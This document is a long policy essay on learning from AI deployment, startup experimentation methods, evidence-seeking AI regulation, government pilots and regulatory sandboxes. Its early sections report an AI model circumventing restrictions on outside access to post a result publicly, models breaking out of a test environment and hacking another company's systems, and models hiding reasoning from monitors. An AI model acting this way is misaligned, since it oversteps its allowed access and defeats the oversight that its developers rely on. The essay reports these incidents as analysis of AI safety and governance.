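Trials with people also differ from real conditions. The volunteers in the biology trial were not trying to hurt anyone, and the researchers supplied the laboratory and materials. A real attacker would have to obtain both, but might have more than eight weeks and get help from other people.

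### Learning from release

AI companies try to close this gap by learning from real use. Under iterative deployment, a company releases increasingly powerful systems in stages so that it and the rest of society can learn from each one before the next. OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* defended this approach in 2023, arguing that it would be very difficult to plan without experience because most expert predictions about AI had been wrong. Releasing weaker systems first would let people find problems while the stakes were fairly low and give governments time to regulate. Developers would also face fewer situations in which they had only "one shot to get it right". This is close to Lindblom's argument for small steps.

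OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment*, published in 2025, explained the assumption behind the policy: OpenAI had come to believe that AI improves continuously. On this view, the best way to make the next system safe is to learn from the current one, so "deployment aids rather than opposes safety". OpenAI said that in 2019, when it initially withheld its language model GPT-2, it had instead expected powerful AI to arrive in a sudden leap, which would make existing systems useful mainly for practising caution.

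Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of policy research, objected to this history. According to the technology news site The Decoder, he argued that the staged release of GPT-2 was already an example of iterative deployment. If so, a company can learn from release and still be very cautious at each stage. Fortune (2025) reported that he also thought the new text made OpenAI more inclined to release a model unless there was incontrovertible evidence of immediate danger. People who agree on releasing systems in stages can still disagree about whether the developer must show that the next stage is safe or critics must show that it is dangerous.

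A company that releases a model also has no comparison group like the one that made METR's first trial informative. Although it can see how people use the model, it can't tell what they would have done without it.

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a more cautious version of learning by acting. OpenAI first gave a few of its own staff access to a model that could work alone for long periods. The model got around restrictions on its access to the outside world. In one case it did so to post a result publicly, and other people used the result even though OpenAI quickly closed the post. OpenAI's existing tests had missed such behaviour, so it paused access and built new tests from the failures. It also added a monitor that examines a whole series of actions, because each step can look harmless by itself.

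OpenAI then recreated some of the situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the bad behaviour, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be low severity. It restored limited access and reported no serious attempts to get around the safeguards in the following weeks. This is good evidence that staged use can reveal problems that tests miss, but weaker evidence that the new safeguards will catch kinds of problems OpenAI has not yet seen.

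### Errors that nobody can correct

Iterative deployment works only if people can recover from what goes wrong. Critics argue that experience with weak systems may not prepare anyone for the first system that could permanently escape human control. A weak model may behave well because it lacks the ability to do serious harm, or because it expects people to catch it. Releasing systems gradually does not help much if the important change happens suddenly, for instance because AI starts to improve itself quickly. Critics add that developers can learn a lot without building stronger models, for example by studying how existing ones work inside.

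The results on grader-following strengthen this objection. A model that does what it expects graders to reward could pass every stage of a gradual release, as long as graders could still affect it. Its developers would become more confident with each success and might give it more power.

OpenAI has replied, in part, that it would change its approach as the danger grew. In 2023 it said it would significantly alter its plans if the balance of benefits and harms shifted. In 2025 it suggested limiting a dangerous model to trusted users, or releasing technology the model had developed rather than the model itself. These measures would reduce the harm from misuse, but they would help less if the model were already dangerous inside the company.

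In *An Alien Mind*, OpenAI's chief scientist Pachocki (2026) writes that there is no satisfactory theory of how AI systems will behave in situations unlike their training. Researchers are unlikely to develop one soon without help from more powerful AI, Pachocki writes, so they have to rely on observation. Pachocki also thinks the best argument for training much smarter models quickly is that people will need them to defend against other dangerous AI.

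But Pachocki describes large training runs as experiments whose results sometimes surprise the people running them. If so, an irreversible error could happen before a company releases anything. Forlini's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that OpenAI models broke out of a controlled test environment in July 2026 and hacked another company's systems, and that OpenAI later said it had paused some training for two weeks. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published that August, acknowledged that developing and testing models internally becomes riskier as the models improve.

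Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that OpenAI was slowing work on its next model, Astra, because it could not rule out "critical" hacking abilities. After more tests, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed in September that the model had reached that level. With the right tools, it could find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. To learn this, OpenAI had to build and test the model, which meant creating the danger it was testing for.

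Pachocki concludes that confidence in safety must limit how fast companies build stronger systems, and hopes that voluntary slowdowns will become common until the industry has shared safety standards. Later that month, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* went further in putting analysis before action, proposing that developers be required to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any reinforcement learning run on a frontier model. Ideally, the documentation would be a safety case, a detailed argument from evidence like those used in aviation and nuclear power, though OpenAI says equally rigorous ones will be hard to make for AI.

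Developers still need experiments to write a safety case, and some of the evidence is getting harder to collect. OpenAI has relied heavily on reading the reasoning that models write out before they act. Pachocki reports that this method is becoming less reliable, partly because newer models can do more without writing out their reasoning and can better control what they write.

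## Startup methods and whether they suit advocacy groups

Much like a new business, a small advocacy group has little money, isn't sure who wants what it offers, and has to find out by dealing with people. Business schools teach founders two ways to find out, lean experimentation and effectuation. Researchers have run randomised trials of a method close to lean experimentation.

### Testing a stated guess

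Lean experimentation means testing the assumptions behind a plan cheaply and early, and changing the plan based on the results. Steve Blank and Eric Ries popularised it among entrepreneurs as the "lean startup". Ries borrowed the word "lean" from Toyota's methods for reducing waste in car factories.

*The lean startup method* (Leatherbee and Katila, 2020) describes the steps. Founders write down their assumptions under nine headings, such as who the customers are, what they will get and what it will cost to supply them. They treat each assumption as a hypothesis and interview customers and others who might show it is wrong. They often bring a "minimum viable product", a first version just good enough to get a reaction. If the answers count against the idea, they "pivot" to a different one and repeat the steps.

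Suppose an advocacy group wants a law that makes companies report AI incidents, and assumes that hospital managers will support it because hospitals already report medical errors. Before talking to any managers, the group predicts that at least six of the ten it plans to ask will sign a public letter. If only two sign, the group knows something in its reasoning was wrong, and can ask the other eight why they declined.

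Leatherbee and Katila followed 152 teams through an eight-week course in the method, run by the US National Science Foundation. Teams that did more interviews were more likely to settle on an idea, and the interviews also gave them new ideas. Writing down more hypotheses did not lead teams to do more interviews. Teams with business school graduates were the least likely to formulate hypotheses, which Leatherbee and Katila attribute to their training in learning by thinking. But when those teams did interview people, they settled on an idea faster than the other teams. Analytical training may therefore make people slower to start testing but better at interpreting the results.

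### Starting from means and partners

In effectuation, people start with the means and partners they have, let goals form along the way, and risk only what they can afford to lose. Saras Sarasvathy, a business scholar, developed the idea by asking experienced entrepreneurs to think aloud as they worked through the problems of starting a company, and published the theory in 2001. Perry, Chandler and Markova (2012), in *Entrepreneurial Effectuation*, quote her distinction between "causation", in which people choose the means to produce a given effect, and effectuation, in which they choose among the effects their given means could produce.

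The entrepreneurs begin with who they are, what they know and whom they know. They decide how much they are willing to lose, then take their idea to people nearby. Some commit money or time, which changes what the business can do. *What are the practices of Expert Entrepreneurs?* explains that these partners largely determine which market the company ends up in.

An advocate who used to manage safety at a hospital might begin by approaching former colleagues instead of pursuing a national bill. If two hospitals offered to share their records of AI errors, the advocate might set up a reporting scheme for medical AI, even though nobody had planned one. The advocate would learn what was possible from who was willing to help, without making a prediction first, whereas the group in the lean version learned from a prediction that failed.

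Effectuation can therefore help a group get started when it knows too little to state a useful hypothesis. It helps less with sign uncertainty, because partners' willingness to join does not show that the resulting project does good. Affordable loss also needs a broader definition for an advocacy group than for a business. Founders count their own money and time, but a failed campaign can also use up lawmakers' goodwill towards other groups, which never agreed to the risk.

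### What the startup studies found

Arnaldo Camuffo and three colleagues reported the first trial in 2020, in *A Scientific Approach to Entrepreneurial Decision Making*. They gave 116 Italian startups ten training sessions on getting feedback from the market and judging whether an idea was feasible. They taught a randomly chosen group to predict how an idea would perform and test the prediction rigorously, as scientists do, and let the others follow their own intuitions. Over about a year, the startups taught to do this performed better and were more likely to switch to a different idea, but they were not more likely to drop out early.

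The larger replication changed some of those findings. *A scientific approach to entrepreneurial decision-making* (Camuffo, Gambardella and colleagues, 2024) combined the original trial with three new ones in Milan, Turin and London, for a total of 759 firms. Both groups learned the same tools, including interviews, surveys and the nine-heading plan. Only the treatment group learned to develop a theory of why the business would create value, derive hypotheses from it and design tests for them.

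One firm in the treatment group sold consumer electronics. Its founder theorized that customers knew little about technology and wanted a solution to a specific problem. To test this, the firm advertised some memory cards as solutions for particular devices and others just as memory cards. The cards advertised for particular devices sold much better.

Across the four trials, 34% of the firms gave up their projects during the study. The scientific training raised the chance of giving up by 9.8 percentage points, and trained firms stopped about 2.7 weeks earlier on average. It also made firms 8.3 points more likely to change direction exactly once, and 3.7 points less likely to do so more than twice. The new trials did not replicate the first trial's finding that trained founders changed direction more often overall.

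Firms that received the scientific training earned about €7,000 more on average, but the evidence for this is weaker than the evidence on giving up. Many firms earned nothing, one earned almost €1.5 million, and only the Turin trial found a clear gain when analyzed separately. Camuffo and colleagues treat giving up as a good outcome because it frees founders to do something better. That is plausible, though nobody can observe what the abandoned projects would have earned.

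The training changed firms' behaviour only modestly, raising their scores for scientific decision-making by about a third of a point on a scale from 0 to 5. It is encouraging that such a small change had visible effects, but its size also shows how hard it is to get people to test their own ideas.

Website owners can experiment even more cheaply with A/B tests, in which they randomly show each visitor one of two versions of a page and compare what the visitors do. Koning, Hasan and Chatterji (2019), in *Experimentation and Startup Performance*, studied about 35,000 startups from 2015 to 2018 and linked the use of A/B testing tools to 11% more page views. The published version, *Experimentation and Start-up Performance* (2022), reports that performance improved by 30% to 100% after a year of use. The startups chose when to adopt the tools, so some of the improvement may have come from better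 management. Young firms that used the tools also failed faster, and only about one firm in six adopted them.

The evidence for effectuation is mostly correlational. *A meta-analytic review of effectuation and venture performance* (Read, Song and Smit, 2009) combined studies covering 9,897 new ventures and found that three of effectuation's principles correlated with better performance. It had to take its measures of effectuation from studies designed for other purposes. A later meta-analysis of 31 studies, *The impact of decision-making styles* (2022), found that effectuation and goal-driven planning both correlated with better performance, effectuation slightly more strongly. *Effectuation and Causation Decision-Making* pooled only 12 studies and found an overall effect of about zero.

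*The effectiveness of effectuation* (Chen, Liu and Chen, 2021) found a stronger link between effectuation and performance in older firms. This is surprising because Sarasvathy expected effectuation to matter most in new businesses. The reason may be that successful older firms have more partners and spare money, which make effectuation easier. If so, some of the correlation arises because success leads to effectuation.

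### Whether cheap tests favour small ideas

Some of the researchers behind the trials are also critics of the lean startup. Felin, Gambardella and colleagues argue in *Lean startup and the business model* that the method pushes founders towards ideas they can test quickly with customers. They compare this to looking for lost keys under a streetlight because that is where the light is. Customers can easily judge a small improvement to a familiar product, but they struggle to judge something they have never imagined. Rival founders can also see the obvious opportunities, so these are seldom the most valuable.

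Felin and colleagues want founders to begin with their own theory of what problem they are solving and why their solution would work. Founders can then use the theory to decide which experiment is worth running, even if it is expensive. Felin and colleagues object to a line in a book Blank co-wrote that calls a hypothesis "just a fancy word for guess". If the first idea is only a guess, a series of small changes to it is unlikely to produce a radically better one.

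A theory also helps founders decide whom to believe when customers disagree. In *A Scientific Method for Startups*, Felin, Gambardella and colleagues (2024) point out that interviewing more customers produces more disagreement. They suggest looking for other evidence too, such as whether skilled people will join the company or whether a key technical problem has a solution.

Bocken and Snihur, in a reply also called *Lean startup and the business model* (2020), argue that Blank and Ries's method was meant to reduce uncertainty and involve other people, not to generate ideas, though new business models can emerge along the way. Leatherbee and Katila's results give this some support, since interviews led teams to new hypotheses and helped them judge old ones.

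Felin and colleagues cite the first Italian trial as support, and the replication strengthens their case. But both groups in the trials were already running businesses and talking to customers, and only one was taught to form a theory. The trials are good evidence for thinking before each test, but they had no group that only thought, so they provide no evidence for postponing tests until the theory is settled. The thinking was also brief, since founders learned the method in a short course and applied it while they worked.

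This suggests that an AI safety advocacy group should write down why it expects a campaign to help and what result would change its mind, and then try the campaign. It doesn't help a funder decide how much to spend on years of research into whether faster AI progress is good or bad. A founder can drop a bad theory when sales disappoint, and the trials lasted long enough for founders to see sales, but strategists have no comparable feedback on long-run risk.

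### When the customer is a lawmaker

Sales are useful evidence because customers give up money they could have spent on something else. An advocacy group's money usually comes from donors, who rarely experience the effects of the policies it promotes. The nearest substitute for a sale is a commitment that carries political risk for a lawmaker, such as sponsoring a bill or signing a public statement. ControlAI, a campaign group, asks the politicians it briefs to sign such a statement, but a signature does not show that the policy would work.

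There are also too few lawmakers for most A/B tests. Suppose an advocacy group sends one pitch to 50 US senators and a reworded version to the other 50, and 20% of the first 50 agree to a meeting. For the test to have about an 80% chance of detecting a difference, roughly 45% of the other 50 would have to agree, and few changes in wording have that large an effect. A test on a website with 100,000 visitors can detect a difference of less than one percentage point.

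The senators would also talk to each other. Camuffo and colleagues taught their two groups at separate times and put founders who knew each other in the same group, so that the training would not spread. Advocates can't separate senators who sit on the same committees. If one senator's staff learned that another office had received a different argument, they might reasonably wonder which one the advocates believed.

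A startup can show an unpopular feature to a hundred users and then remove it, but when advocates try an unpopular demand in one state, opponents may quote it in the next, so the first trial can affect the second. Opponents also adapt, and a message that works well this year may work badly once an industry group has prepared an answer. A test in which nobody argues back will therefore overstate how well the message works.

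### A charity that began in one country

The Lead Exposure Elimination Project (LEEP) shows that policy advocates can sometimes work much as Blank and Ries recommend. Lucia Coulter and Jack Rafferty founded it in 2020 to get lead out of paint, which can poison children who swallow the dust or flakes. They started in Malawi, where they bought paints from shops and had a laboratory test them. Many contained dangerous amounts of lead.

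LEEP took the results to the Malawi Bureau of Standards, which agreed to start monitoring paint for lead. LEEP also helped manufacturers find lead-free ingredients. When it later retested paints, it estimated that lead paint's share of the market had fallen by about half. It has used the same approach in many other countries.

At each stage, the founders could have discovered that they were wrong. If the first samples had been free of lead, the founders could have moved to another country, having lost little more than the cost of paint and laboratory fees. If officials had ignored the results, or manufacturers had ignored the officials, a second round of tests would have shown it. LEEP had no comparable country as a control, but a large fall soon after officials and manufacturers changed what they did is fairly good evidence that the work contributed.

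A lot of analysis preceded LEEP's first attempt. Medical researchers had established over decades that lead harms children, so LEEP did not need to test whether reducing exposure would help. Charity Entrepreneurship, which helped launch LEEP, had also compared many ideas for new charities before recommending this one. It was still uncertain whether a small group could get a government to act, and trying is a good way to find that out.

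AI policy groups can copy LEEP's order of work more easily than the conditions it worked under. Lead in paint directly causes harm, while the number of incident reports a company files may have little to do with the chance of a catastrophe. Malawi was also one of many countries where LEEP could work, so a failure there would probably have done little damage elsewhere. Only a few governments have much power over the most advanced AI companies, and those companies have far more reason to fight a costly rule than a paint manufacturer has to defend one ingredient.

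### What an AI policy group could test cheaply

Public messages are among the easiest things to test, because a group can show them to thousands of people who don't know one another. In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) ran three survey experiments in which they randomly assigned 10,800 participants to read news headlines about AI's catastrophic risks, its immediate harms or its benefits. The headlines about catastrophe made people more worried about catastrophic risks but no less worried about immediate harms, which remained the greater concern. This is evidence against critics' argument that talk of extinction draws attention away from problems such as bias and misinformation.

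Here a cheap experiment directly addressed uncertainty about whether a message would help or harm. Some advocates had reason to fear that warning about extinction would set back work on present harms, and the result should reduce that fear. But the experiments measured only what people thought just after reading a few headlines, not whether anyone voted differently months later or how lawmakers divided their limited time between the two kinds of risk.

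A survey also leaves out much of what makes a message matter in politics, such as who says it and when. Jacob Coxon's resignation post probably spread so widely because it came from an Anthropic researcher soon after the break-ins of summer 2026. A survey testing the same words a year earlier might have predicted a much smaller response.

The group that wants incident reporting could still learn a lot for a modest sum. It could compare two explanations of the law in a survey with 1,000 people in each group, enough to reliably detect a difference of about six percentage points. It could ask a dozen safety engineers to fill in a draft form for an invented incident and see which questions they misunderstand. It could invite a hostile lawyer to look for loopholes, or ask a few insurers whether they would pay for the data. Before each test, the group should write down what it expects and what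 it would change if it were wrong, as founders in the startup trials were taught to do.

A small test wouldn't show whether the law made a catastrophe less likely, or whether the campaign would turn a political party against AI safety for ten years. A government pilot could show more about how the rule works, but an advocacy group can't run one by itself.

Felin's streetlight problem is a particular danger for advocacy groups. A group that keeps only the ideas it can test may focus on better forms and more popular slogans, and give up on an agreement between the United States and China because nobody can try one on a small scale. But parts of such an agreement are easier to test. For example, engineers could test in a single data centre whether inspectors can tell if its chips are training a new model or running an old one. If the inspectors couldn't, advocates would know they needed another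 way to verify an agreement before asking either government to sign it.

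## Rules and pilots designed to produce evidence

Unlike an advocacy group, a government can learn by ordering companies to hand over information and by trying a policy on a few places or firms before applying it to everyone. But people disagree about how much evidence a government needs before it regulates AI at all, and governments have a mixed record of learning from pilots.

### Whether the evidence has to come first

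In 2024, opponents of California's SB 1047 often complained that it addressed dangers nobody had observed. When Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it, he called for an approach "based on empirical evidence and science". The same year, Rishi Bommasani of Stanford University and 16 co-authors argued that lawmakers should require strong evidence of risk before adopting any "highly committal" AI policy.

*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) replied that insisting on strong evidence first can make the evidence harder to get. AI companies hold much of the relevant information and tend to publish what suits them. After Microsoft launched Bing Chat in February 2023, users found that it sometimes threatened them. Microsoft fixed the problem but never published a report on the cause. Some risks are also hard to measure in a laboratory, or give no warning. The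 space shuttle Challenger had flown nine times before the 1986 disaster, and those successes helped lead engineers to neglect safety warnings.

Casper and his co-authors also point out that industries have often asked for more research to delay regulation. In 1965 a cancer doctor told Congress to take no action on tobacco without "reasonably positive evidence". In 1990 Fred Singer, arguing against action on climate change, called the science too uncertain to justify anything drastic. They print both remarks next to a passage from a 2024 letter against SB 1047, with the subjects blacked out, and ask readers to guess which is which.

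The resemblance shows that the argument is easy to abuse, but not that it is wrong about AI. By 1965 the US Surgeon General had concluded that smoking causes lung cancer, while the evidence that AI could cause a catastrophe is still mostly indirect. The dangers of tobacco and fossil fuels also turned out to be real, whereas the famine predicted in *The Population Bomb* did not arrive. If governments had demanded better evidence for the prediction, they might have spared many people from forced sterilisation.

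The more useful part of the reply distinguishes "substantive" rules, which limit what developers may do with their systems, from "process" rules, which limit how they go about it. A ban on a food ingredient is substantive, while a requirement to print nutrition facts is a process rule. Scientists' uncertainty about an ingredient may be a good reason to postpone a ban, but it is also a good reason to make companies list the ingredient on the packet. Casper and colleagues conclude that uncertainty about AI can justify waiting before banning certain models, but strengthens the case for making companies register and test them.

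### Making companies write things down

Rules like these are evidence-seeking policies, which are rules or institutions whose first purpose is to produce information about risks. Casper and colleagues list 15 of them. Nine would make developers register their most advanced systems or document details such as the computing power used, the results of internal and independent risk assessments, security measures, or how they would shut a system down. Two more would give companies a reason to take the paperwork seriously by showing all of it to governments and a redacted version to the public, and by letting courts compare a company's documents with its competitors'. The other four are government AI institutes, labels on AI-generated content, protection for whistleblowers, and incident reporting.

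Without such rules, companies have a reason to avoid creating evidence. Lawyers commonly advise engineers not to describe dangers in emails, because an opposing lawyer might show the emails to a jury. A duty to document risks takes away the option of leaving them unwritten. But if companies must document only the risks they find, they may stop looking, so the law has to require testing as well as a record of the results.

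In February 2025, by Casper and colleagues' count, the European Union had fully adopted nine of the 15 policies. The United States and Britain had each adopted one, a government AI institute. California's SB 53 has since required large developers to report serious safety incidents.

The paper considers the downside of registration "practically negligible", since the worst outcome it predicts is that some companies fill in unnecessary forms. This leaves out the political effects. As Leicht warned, even a reporting duty can unite opponents and make the next bill harder to pass. A process rule can therefore still be a mistake, though probably a less harmful one than a ban.

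Companies may also fear that information from the first rule will lead to stricter ones. Casper and colleagues answer that this would happen only if the information persuaded policymakers, and that a democracy shouldn't need protection from facts. That is a good answer for voters, but it gives a company that expects the facts to look bad a reason to fight the first rule.

### How far the two sides still differ

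In July 2025, Bommasani, the same 16 co-authors and three others published a fuller statement of their position in *Science*. They acknowledged that tobacco and fossil fuel companies had used uncertainty to prevent action. They also listed several authors' ties to AI companies, which answered part of an earlier complaint by Casper and colleagues, who had found that the 2024 article did not disclose five authors' commercial affiliations.

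Bommasani and colleagues now wanted governments to generate evidence as well as wait for it. They recommended requiring major AI companies to tell the public more about their safety practices, encouraging tests before release, and monitoring harms afterwards. They also wanted legal protection for outside researchers, who can lose access to a model or face a lawsuit for testing its safeguards. Much of this overlaps with the list of 15, so people who want strong evidence before strict rules could support the same reporting law as people who want rules soon.

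They might still disagree about who should have to report. Bommasani and colleagues warn against relying only on how much money or computing power a company used for training, because neither is a good measure of danger. Casper and colleagues accept that these are poor measures but see no workable alternative until government agencies can do their own evaluations of the models. If a reporting threshold is badly drawn, the main result is too many or too few reports, which an agency can correct.

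The harder disagreement is over what would justify going beyond reporting. Bommasani and colleagues want evidence of "marginal risk", the danger AI adds to what people could already do with tools such as search engines. The biology trial described earlier measured almost exactly this, but couldn't rule out that AI had doubled novices' chances of success. Lawmakers who wait for a clear measurement may therefore wait through several generations of models.

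People can also call for more evidence as a respectable way to avoid acting. An article in Transformer, a publication about AI policy, suggests asking them what evidence would be enough. They could answer with an if-then commitment, which sets out in advance what a company must do if its model can do a certain thing, such as replace an expert adviser on biological weapons. People who think no model will ever do this can agree without taking on much, since at first companies would only have to write the plan and run the tests. Anyone who refuses to say what ability should trigger action may simply not want regulation.

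The article called for a law that would make companies adopt such plans and keep to them. The law would not dictate the plans' contents, because nobody yet knew enough to write good triggers into law. If lawmakers waited until a model crossed the line, legislation could take another two years. Bommasani and colleagues also recommend if-then protocols, so here too the two sides are closer than the slogans suggest.

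### Decisions that don't wait for the results

Governments can also produce evidence by running pilots. *Trying It Out* (Jowell, 2003), a review that Roger Jowell led for Britain's Cabinet Office, drew on a survey of government departments and interviews with officials and three ministers. It reported well over 100 pilots that had finished in the previous five years or were still running. Everyone interviewed favoured testing policies before introducing them nationally, but ministers had often already promised the policy being tested, and sometimes introduced it before the results came in.

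One pilot paid 16- to 19-year-olds from poorer families to stay in education. It began in 15 areas in 1999 and tested several versions, some paying the parent and others the student. More young people stayed in education, and paying the student worked better. But members of parliament from neighbouring areas put intense pressure on the government to extend the scheme to their constituents. A pilot of a reporting duty would probably have the opposite problem, because the companies in it would ask why their competitors were exempt.

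Governments can also use a pilot to avoid a decision, in the hope that money or political will appears later or that people lose interest. British officials call this kicking an issue into the "long grass". An AI company that opposed a reporting law might therefore benefit from proposing a long pilot.

Short pilots can mislead as well. The review cites accounts of several that measured a policy before it had time to work and wrongly suggested that it was failing. An incident-reporting scheme, for example, might receive very few reports in its first six months because companies were still working out what counts as an incident.

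Kenya's government moved even faster than Britain's. In June 2010, researchers began testing a plan to hire extra primary school teachers on short contracts. Under political pressure, the ministry hired 18,000 such teachers in October, a year before the trial ended. China's central government set a detailed timetable for national adoption before starting about three in ten of its policy experiments.

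A pilot can still be useful after the government has decided on a policy. Jowell distinguishes "impact" pilots, which test whether a policy works, from "process" pilots, which test how best to deliver it. If a legislature has passed a reporting law, a process pilot can show which questions on the form confuse people. It becomes misleading only when ministers present it as a test of whether the law was a good idea.

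### Tests in unusually good conditions

China has experimented with policy on a larger scale than almost any other country. *Policy Experimentation in China* (Wang and Yang, 2021) uses 19,812 government documents to trace 633 experiments that 98 central ministries and commissions started between 1980 and 2020. A ministry usually tried a policy in a few provinces, cities or counties, sometimes in several waves, and then decided whether to extend it nationwide.

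The official guidelines call for representative test sites, but in 80.7% of the experiments the sites were richer on average than the places left out. For example, the government tested its carbon trading scheme in Beijing, Shanghai and five other places, all among the country's most developed, before introducing it nationally. Career incentives explain nearly half of the preference for richer sites. Ambitious local politicians were keen to take part, and ministers tended to choose places run by people they had ties to.

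Those politicians also tried harder than usual during experiments. Local governments spent almost 5% more on the policy area being tested, and the extra spending did not appear when the policy went national. Some of the policies' apparent success therefore came from extra money and attention.

The central government did not fully correct for this. Wang and Yang showed it by looking at test sites that received unexpected income from land sales during an experiment. The government was significantly more likely to adopt the policies tested there nationally, even though the windfall had nothing to do with their quality. After adoption, places that resembled the test sites benefited substantially more than the rest.

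The experiments still had some value. About 46% of the policies never became national ones, so the government evidently didn't approve everything it tried. But the experiments erred predictably towards too much optimism. A voluntary pilot of AI reporting would have the same bias, since careful companies are the most likely to join.

The Kenyan trial shows that a programme's results can depend heavily on who runs it. *Experimental evidence on scaling up education reforms in Kenya* (Bold, Kimenyi and colleagues, 2018) reports on 192 government schools, randomly divided into three groups of 64. Schools in one group received an extra teacher managed by the charity World Vision, those in another received one managed by the government, and those in the third received none. Under the charity, pupils' test scores rose by about 0.18 standard deviations, enough to move an average pupil to about the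 57th percentile. Under the government, the effect was indistinguishable from zero, although the teachers' contracts were the same.

The charity managed its teachers more closely than the government did. According to J-PAL's *The Effect of a Contract Teacher Program Scale-up on Student Learning*, 73% of the charity's teachers were in class when expected, compared with 63% of the government's, and the charity paid its teachers late less often. The teachers' union was also fighting the national programme and demanding permanent jobs. The short contracts were meant to make teachers believe that keeping their jobs depended on their performance, but teachers hired by the government were less likely to believe this. Bold and colleagues treat this explanation as tentative.

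The union's campaign shows the risk of testing a policy before opponents notice it. A few contract teachers might not have provoked the union, but 18,000 did, and the dispute seems to have weakened the policy even in schools that were part of the trial. AI companies might similarly tolerate a small reporting pilot and then fight the national law. If a respected nonprofit ran the pilot, its success would also be weak evidence of how well a government agency would do the job.

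In Kenya, schools under government management did well when the ministry paid teachers more, hired them centrally and trained parents' committees to oversee them. Only four schools had this combination, so the evidence is weak. The national programme adopted none of the designs that had worked under government management.

### What happens to a good result

Officials may ignore a trial even when it is well run and cheap to act on. *Bottlenecks for Evidence Adoption* (DellaVigna, Kim and Linos, 2024) followed up 73 randomised trials that 30 US cities had run with a behavioural science team between 2015 and 2019. The trials tested small changes to letters and emails, such as a simpler notice asking people to pay a traffic fine. City staff had helped design the trials, and the changes cost very little. Two to six years later, the cities were using the tested version in only 27% of cases.

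The strength of the result made little difference. Cities adopted 30% of the changes that had clearly worked and 25% of those that had appeared to make things worse. Whether the city had already been sending the letter before the trial mattered much more. Cities adopted the new wording in 67% of trials (14 of 21) when they had already been sending the letter, but in 12% (6 of 52) when the team had created a new letter for the trial, mostly because they stopped sending any letter at all. This gap was 55 percentage points, while researchers and practitioners had expected about 11.

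DellaVigna and colleagues think the main cause was inertia. Changing the wording of a letter that already goes out every month is easy, while sending a new one requires somebody to make it part of their job. As a result, the cities got only about a third of the improvement they could have had by adopting everything that worked. When asked what would help, city employees put more weight on leaders making adoption a priority than on stronger evidence.

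These were minor changes that nobody had much reason to oppose, so evidence might matter more or less when the stakes are higher. The British review describes one larger case, a pilot of information packs for people selling their homes. The pilot covered 159 existing homes and 30 new ones, found clear benefits for buyers and sellers, and helped win over some opponents. The government then delayed the scheme because parliament had no time to pass the necessary law.

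For AI policy, the American result suggests adding new questions to work that companies and officials already do. If an agency already collects a yearly safety report from each developer, it can easily keep a question that proves useful in a trial. A separate reporting scheme may disappear when its funding runs out, even if people learned a lot from it. A law could also specify in advance what the agency must do with the results, much like an if-then commitment by the government.

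### AI sandboxes so far

The most common pilot in AI policy is the regulatory sandbox, in which companies test new products under a regulator's supervision. Some sandboxes also exempt companies from certain rules during the test. The EU's AI Act requires every member state to have at least one sandbox in operation, with an original deadline of August 2026.

According to the European Parliamentary Research Service's *AI regulatory sandboxes* (2026), only Spain had a working sandbox in August 2025. Five other countries were setting one up, four had said they intended to, and 16 had not announced any plans. According to The Regulatory Review's *Will AI Regulatory Sandboxes Work?* (2026), Spain's was still the only one in May 2026, when EU negotiators agreed to postpone the deadline for countries to have one by a year. That change took effect in July, so the other countries have until August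 2027. The EU's AI Office may now also open its own sandbox.

Ahern (2025), in *Operationalising AI regulatory sandboxes under the EU AI Act*, identifies three difficulties: building the capacity to run a sandbox, coordinating between countries, and attracting companies. Poor coordination could bias the evidence. If countries interpret the Act differently, companies can choose the most lenient sandbox, and regulators will learn mostly about companies that wanted lenient treatment.

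Spain's sandbox took in 12 AI systems that the Act classes as high-risk, a category that includes software for hiring or credit decisions. In December 2025, the Spanish regulator published technical guides on complying with the Act, based on this experience. Six months later, the Spanish government's *Government successfully concludes Europe’s first artificial intelligence sandbox* (2026) presented the guides as a practical reference for companies while official standards were still awaiting approval. The same EU amendment that delayed the sandboxes also gave companies more time to prepare for the high-risk rules, so the guides arrived early enough to be useful, unlike the results of many British pilots.

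In Jowell's terms, however, this was a process pilot. It showed companies how to comply but not whether compliance makes AI safer, and the government that ran it was also the one that judged it a success. Twelve systems are also far too few to reveal rare harms, and even a perfect record in the sandbox could not rule out a high rate of failure. If 22% of such systems went on to cause serious harm, there would still be about a 5% chance that none of a random 12 did (0.78¹² ≈ 0.05).

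Britain helped invent regulatory sandboxes when its financial regulator opened one for new financial products in 2016. Cullen International (2024) listed Britain among seven European countries with regulatory sandboxes and found none in most of the countries it surveyed. In 2024, Britain's medicines regulator launched the AI Airlock, where it works with the makers of a few medical AI products on what safety evidence they should provide. Like the Spanish sandbox, the Airlock mainly helps a regulator work out how to apply existing rules to new products.

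In the United States, IAPP's *Global AI Sandboxes* (2025) reported that Delaware had approved an AI sandbox and that Oklahoma was considering one. Utah had already created an office in 2024 that can relax state rules for companies that test AI products under an agreement with it. The office studied mental health chatbots first, and in 2025 the legislature passed a law that, among other things, requires these chatbots to tell users they are not human. This is a fairly good example of a state studying a product before regulating it, but it doesn't show that the law protects anyone, and lawmakers might have thought of the rule without the office.

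Sandboxes offer little help with catastrophic risk. They mostly attract companies that want a regulator's help bringing a product to market, and the EU-level sandbox will give priority to small and medium-sized firms, according to CADE's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force*. The models that worry AI safety strategists come from a few very large developers, which can afford their own lawyers and need a sandbox less.

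### Learning from a handful of companies

There are too few developers for a government to run a reporting trial the way the Kenyan researchers ran theirs. It would learn almost nothing from dividing six companies into two groups, and the groups wouldn't stay separate, since a company outside the trial could copy its competitors' reports to look responsible. Groups mix even in large trials of ordinary policies. In GAIN, an American welfare programme that Jowell mentions, only about half of the people assigned to the programme received it, and about half of the comparison group got at least part of what it offered.

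A government could instead apply the duty to every large developer and randomise something smaller. Suppose an agency receives 200 incident reports in a year and picks 50 at random to investigate thoroughly. If ten of the 50 omit something important, the agency can estimate that about 20% of all the reports do, with a plausible range of roughly 10% to 30%. It could then use a revised form for a random half of the next year's incidents and see whether the change made omissions less common.

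This test avoids the bias that comes from relying on volunteers, and the agency that runs it will also have to run the system. The investigators would still need access to the companies' records to find incidents that nobody reported.

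## What the governance attempts of 2023 revealed

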